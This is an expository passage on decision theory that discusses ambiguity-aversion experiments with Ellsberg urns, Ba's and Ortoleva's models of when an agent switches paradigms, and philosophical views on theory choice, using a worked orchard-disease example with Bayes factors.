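In one experiment, 290 students ranked their disbelief in four propositions about the colour of a ball drawn from Ellsberg's three-colour urn: "red", "black", "red or yellow", and "black or yellow". They did the same for an urn of 1,000 balls, one red, two black or yellow, and the rest green. They then chose four times between Ellsberg's bets on the first urn, for imaginary prizes. The ranks counted as ambiguity averse if a student disbelieved "red" less than "black" and "black or yellow" less than "red or yellow".

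| What students did | Showed ambiguity aversion |
|---|---|
| Ranked disbelief, 90-ball urn | 8.62% |
| Ranked disbelief, 1,000-ball urn | 5.17% |
| Bet on the 90-ball urn, first round | 48.97% |
| Bet on the 90-ball urn, four rounds combined | 1.38% |

In the first round of bets, ambiguity aversion was about as common as in other experiments, but few of the same students had shown it in their ranks. The correlation between ranks and bets was only 0.07, which was not statistically significant. This supports the view that people can avoid a bet without thinking it less likely to win. The result fits Ellsberg's rule, under which someone can prefer "red" to "black" while her best estimates for the two are equal. Go and Anderson, however, present it as contrary to Ellsberg, who they say held that bets reflect degrees of belief. In an earlier experiment with 209 students, 41 per cent disbelieved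 the propositions equally.

The way people combine ranks helps explain the low rates in the ranking task. Go and Anderson found that people's disbelief in "A or B" was usually close to the average of their disbelief in A and in B. Anyone who averages and disbelieves "red" less than "black" will also disbelieve "red or yellow" less than "black or yellow", which rules out the Ellsberg pattern. Spohn's rule, which takes the lower of the two ranks, also rules it out. The task could therefore detect ambiguity aversion only in people who combined their ranks in some other way.

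The betting figures are also hard to interpret. Go and Anderson repeated the bets so that indifferent students could divide their choices, and they say this is why the figure fell to 1.38 per cent. Yet many students never changed their bets, so the combined figure must depend heavily on how Go and Anderson counted aversion. A student who chose at random would show the Ellsberg pattern in a quarter of first rounds, so indifference could explain some of the 49 per cent, but probably not all of it.

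The ranks may have been too crude to pick up small differences in belief. Students did respond to the contents of the urns, since the median rank rose from 3 for the ordinary urn to 98 for the one full of green balls. But they had nothing to gain by ranking carefully, they always ranked before betting, and they all attended one Canadian university. They also ranked only urns, so we can only infer that the result applies to explanatory frameworks.

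### A threshold for changing models

A person may also keep an old framework because she wants strong evidence before changing her mind. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, describes an agent who uses one model at a time and compares it with a rival using the *Bayes factor*, the probability of the data under the rival divided by their probability under the current model. She switches only if this ratio exceeds a threshold greater than 1. Until then, she maximises expected utility as if her current model were the only one.

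Ba contrasts this agent with ambiguity-averse decision makers who follow maxmin or the smooth rule. The agent has no probabilities for the models themselves and doesn't hedge between them. Savage thought his theory suited only small worlds, and Ba draws on this to argue that people are unlikely to attach well-defined probabilities to every model when some rest on conflicting ideas, such as an earth-centred and a sun-centred universe.

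In the orchard, suppose defenders of the soil account explain the early success of the beetle treatment by saying that growers who spray also clear their ditches. On their model, the treatment should save 60 per cent of orchards, as drainage does. The beetle model predicts 70 per cent. Spraying costs slightly more than draining, so an adviser who uses the soil model recommends drainage. If growers treat a hundred orchards and save seventy, the Bayes factor in favour of the beetle model is

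$$\left(\frac{0.70}{0.60}\right)^{70}\left(\frac{0.30}{0.40}\right)^{30} \approx 8.7.$$

With a threshold of 10, she keeps the soil model. If growers treat ten more orchards and save seven, the total is 77 out of 110 and the Bayes factor is 10.8, so she switches.

Ambiguity aversion would not have kept her draining for so long. Ignoring the small extra cost of the spray, even a maxmin adviser would have adopted the treatment after a hundred orchards. An adviser who initially thought the two models equally likely and averaged them would have put the treatment's chance of success at 0.69. The adviser with the threshold drains because she still uses her old model, although the evidence favors the other by nearly 9 to 1.

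A threshold makes the adviser less likely to drop a correct model because of a lucky run for its rival. If the soil model is exactly right, the chance that the evidence will ever favour a given rival by more than 10 to 1 is at most 1 in 10, however many orchards she watches. This follows from an inequality Jean Ville published in 1939, which Ba uses in a proof. A stricter threshold reduces the risk further but delays the change. Ba mentions the statisticians Kass and Raftery, who recommend a factor of 20 as the standard for strong evidence. At the same rate of success, the adviser would need about 140 treated orchards to reach it.

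A threshold of 10 is easy to confuse with a strong prior belief, because both can lead to a switch at the same point. An adviser who at first thought the soil model ten times as probable as the beetle model, and always used the more probable one, would also switch when the Bayes factor passed 10. If only four of the next ten treated orchards then survived, the Bayes factor would fall to about 3.5, and she would go back to the soil model because her original odds of 10 to 1 would outweigh the evidence. Ba's agent would keep the beetle model until the Bayes factor fell below 1/10. She favors whichever model she is using, much as Bewley's inertia favors the current option.

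It is less clear whether the threshold concerns belief. In an earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba suggests that the threshold could represent stubbornness, status quo bias or the cost of changing paradigms. A stubborn adviser is slow to believe the beetle account, while one who would have to retrain her staff may already believe it and still rely on the old account. Ba's agent has no beliefs about the models apart from the one she uses, so the theory treats these two advisers alike.

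### The handicap of a vague framework

The Bayes factor also penalises a framework that allows many possibilities. Suppose the beetle framework spreads its probability evenly over success rates from 0.40 to 0.90 instead of predicting exactly 0.70. The table compares the evidence for the exact and vague versions against the soil model, which predicts 0.60.

| Orchards treated | Saved | Bayes factor, exactly 0.70 | Bayes factor, 0.40 to 0.90 |
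|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 70 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| 110 | 77 | 10.8 | 2.3 |
| 140 | 98 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| 190 | 133 | 60.6 | 10.1 |

The vague version needs about 190 orchards to pass a threshold of 10. The evidence from the first ten orchards counts slightly against it, because so much of its probability is on success rates far from 0.70.

Ba notes that this penalty helps prevent overfitting, which is the mistake of preferring a model because it is flexible enough to fit anything. The connection with Ellsberg is an inference. If people usually know less about the odds of an innovation, a new framework will often be the vaguer one, and even people who don't mind ambiguity will then be slow to accept it.

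### Which wrong models last

Ba asks when a wrong model can persist forever, even against a competing model that is exactly right. In one example, an artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. His average sales equal the sum of his effort and talent, multiplied by the demand for art. True talent is 1 and true demand is 2, and given the cost of effort, the best effort is 1. The artist is sure of his talent and learns about demand from his sales.

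If he thinks his talent is 2 when it is really 1, he blames poor sales on weak demand and works less. He can end up making no effort and believing that demand is 1 when it is really 2. He then expects sales of (0 + 2) × 1 = 2, which matches his actual sales of (0 + 1) × 2 = 2. Because his model fits perfectly, a correct model cannot outperform it.

An artist who thinks his talent is 0 never settles in this way. When his effort is 1, he infers from his sales that demand is 4, so he works harder. When his effort is 2, he infers that demand is 3, so he eases off. No single level of demand fits both results, and he eventually gives up his low opinion of his talent, however high his threshold.

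Ba proves that, for any threshold above 1, a model can survive against every possible rival from at least one set of starting beliefs if and only if it can lead to a self-confirming equilibrium that people have some chance of settling into for good. In the orchard, if both accounts predict that drainage works 60 per cent of the time, the Bayes factor stays the same while everyone drains, and the soil account survives whether or not it is true. Ba's agent may change her mind if evidence turns up, but she won't run a trial to look for it. In the earlier version, Ba compares her to a scientist who works with Newton's mechanics, knows about general relativity, and doesn't spend resources on experiments to decide between them.

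Ba shows that if a model has no such equilibrium, some slight variant with predictions a little closer to the truth would eventually replace it. People can therefore abandon the model without a big revolution, provided they will consider small changes of every kind. An adviser who only adjusts the depth of the drains may never reach the variant that fits better.

Under some technical conditions, a model can survive against every rival only if its users initially give a probability of at least 1 divided by the threshold to the versions that could support a lasting equilibrium. With a threshold of 10, that is 0.1. If a correct framework has twenty versions that its users consider equally likely, and only one is true, the true version starts with a probability of 0.05. A rival that contained only the true version would eventually fit twenty times better and replace the framework.

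A simple wrong model can be harder to dislodge than a complicated correct one. In Ba's example, a crude two-sided view of politics can outlast a more accurate view among people who don't fully allow for bias in the media they read. Ba also advises proposing an alternative model early, before a person's beliefs become entrenched.

### Reopening the question after a surprise

*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) describes a different trigger for changing models. The agent starts with probabilities for several models and uses the most probable one. If that model gave the news she receives a probability above some threshold, she updates her beliefs within the model by Bayes' rule. Otherwise, she goes back to her original probabilities for all the models, updates those, and chooses the model that is now most probable.

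Suppose she initially thinks the soil model ten times as probable as the beetle model, and her threshold is 5 per cent. She then hears that at least seventy of a hundred treated orchards have survived. The probability of this is about 2.5 per cent under the soil model and about 55 per cent under the beetle model. Because 2.5 per cent is below her threshold, she reconsiders. She then switches to the beetle model, because the news is about 22 times as probable under it, which outweighs her initial ten-to-one odds for the soil model.

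If she instead receives a list of exactly which orchards survived, she will certainly reconsider, because any particular list is extremely improbable. But the list favours the beetle model by only 8.7 to 1, which does not overcome her initial odds of 10 to 1 for the soil model, so she chooses the soil model again. Ba points out that in her own framework, improbable results are a reason to switch only if the rival model makes them sufficiently more probable.

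Ortoleva's basic agent is not averse to ambiguity. The 2010 working paper adds an ambiguity-averse agent who uses a set of models and judges options by maxmin. She reconsiders the whole set if any model in it gave the news a probability below a threshold. Ambiguity aversion affects how she chooses between options, while the threshold determines when she looks for new models, and an agent can have either without the other. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) lets the two interact, so an agent's fear that all her models are wrong fades when one of them explains the evidence well.

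Changing models in this way violates Bayes' rule, which exposes a person to some of the inconsistencies that critics find in ambiguity aversion. Weinstein (2010), one of those critics, shows in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* that if such changes are rare, so that she almost always follows Bayes' rule, she can lose only a small amount to an opponent who exploits her inconsistencies.

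### Theory choice in science

Ba and Ortoleva both take the idea of a paradigm shift from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five standard criteria for choosing between an established theory and "an upstart competitor": accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Familiarity is not one of them, but consistency includes agreement with other accepted theories, which can favour the established theory. In Kuhn's example, earth-centred astronomy fitted the physics of its day, which explained how stones fall, while Copernicus's astronomy did not fit that physics because it had the earth moving.

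Fruitfulness, the power to lead to new findings, seems at least as good a reason to investigate a theory as to believe it. Kuhn thought scientists could share all five of his criteria for choosing between theories and still disagree, because they may apply or weigh them differently. The philosopher Samir Okasha used a theorem about voting to argue that such criteria cannot determine a choice at all, a conclusion that *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* disputes.

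In *The Web of Belief* (1970), the philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian include conservatism among the virtues of a hypothesis, by which they mean that it should conflict with as few existing beliefs as possible. This is advice about what to believe, and it does not depend on disliking unknown odds. It favours the soil account only to the extent that the beetle account conflicts with other things the adviser has reason to believe. If plant pathologists already know of beetles that carry fungi between other trees, conservatism may favour neither account.

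Conservatism can also lead to double counting, much like the extra weight in Ellsberg's rule. Forty years of records might justify starting with odds of 10 to 1 for the soil account. If the adviser also demands that the beetle account become ten times as probable as the soil account, because the soil account has served so well, she is using the same records twice. She would need evidence favoring the beetle account by 100 to 1, and so about twice as many treated orchards as it would take to reach even odds.

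All these comparisons involve theories that somebody has already thought of. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher P. Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their evidence supported equally well. The adviser can set aside some probability for "something else", but she can't update it in the usual way because she can't say how likely seventy successes in a hundred would be if some other theory were true.

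The Bayes factor avoids this problem by comparing only two models, so it does not measure how likely either one is to be true. Suppose she considers the two models equally likely before the trials, and afterward still assigns a probability of 0.5 to causes nobody has proposed. The beetle model then has a probability of about 0.45. Although it is the best available description of the disease, she should still think it more likely false than true.

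If someone later proposes a virus, she could take its probability from the half she had reserved and leave the beetle model 8.7 times as probable as the soil model. Keeping old ratios fixed when a new possibility appears is called *reverse Bayesianism*. Becker, Sofianos and Trautmann tested it in an experiment and found that people did not systematically depart from it when the new situation kept elements of the old one.

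Both accounts could be wrong, because the real cause may be one nobody has thought of. That possibility gives her a reason to pay for research that neither account would lead her to, and she could start with the thirty orchards that died despite being sprayed.
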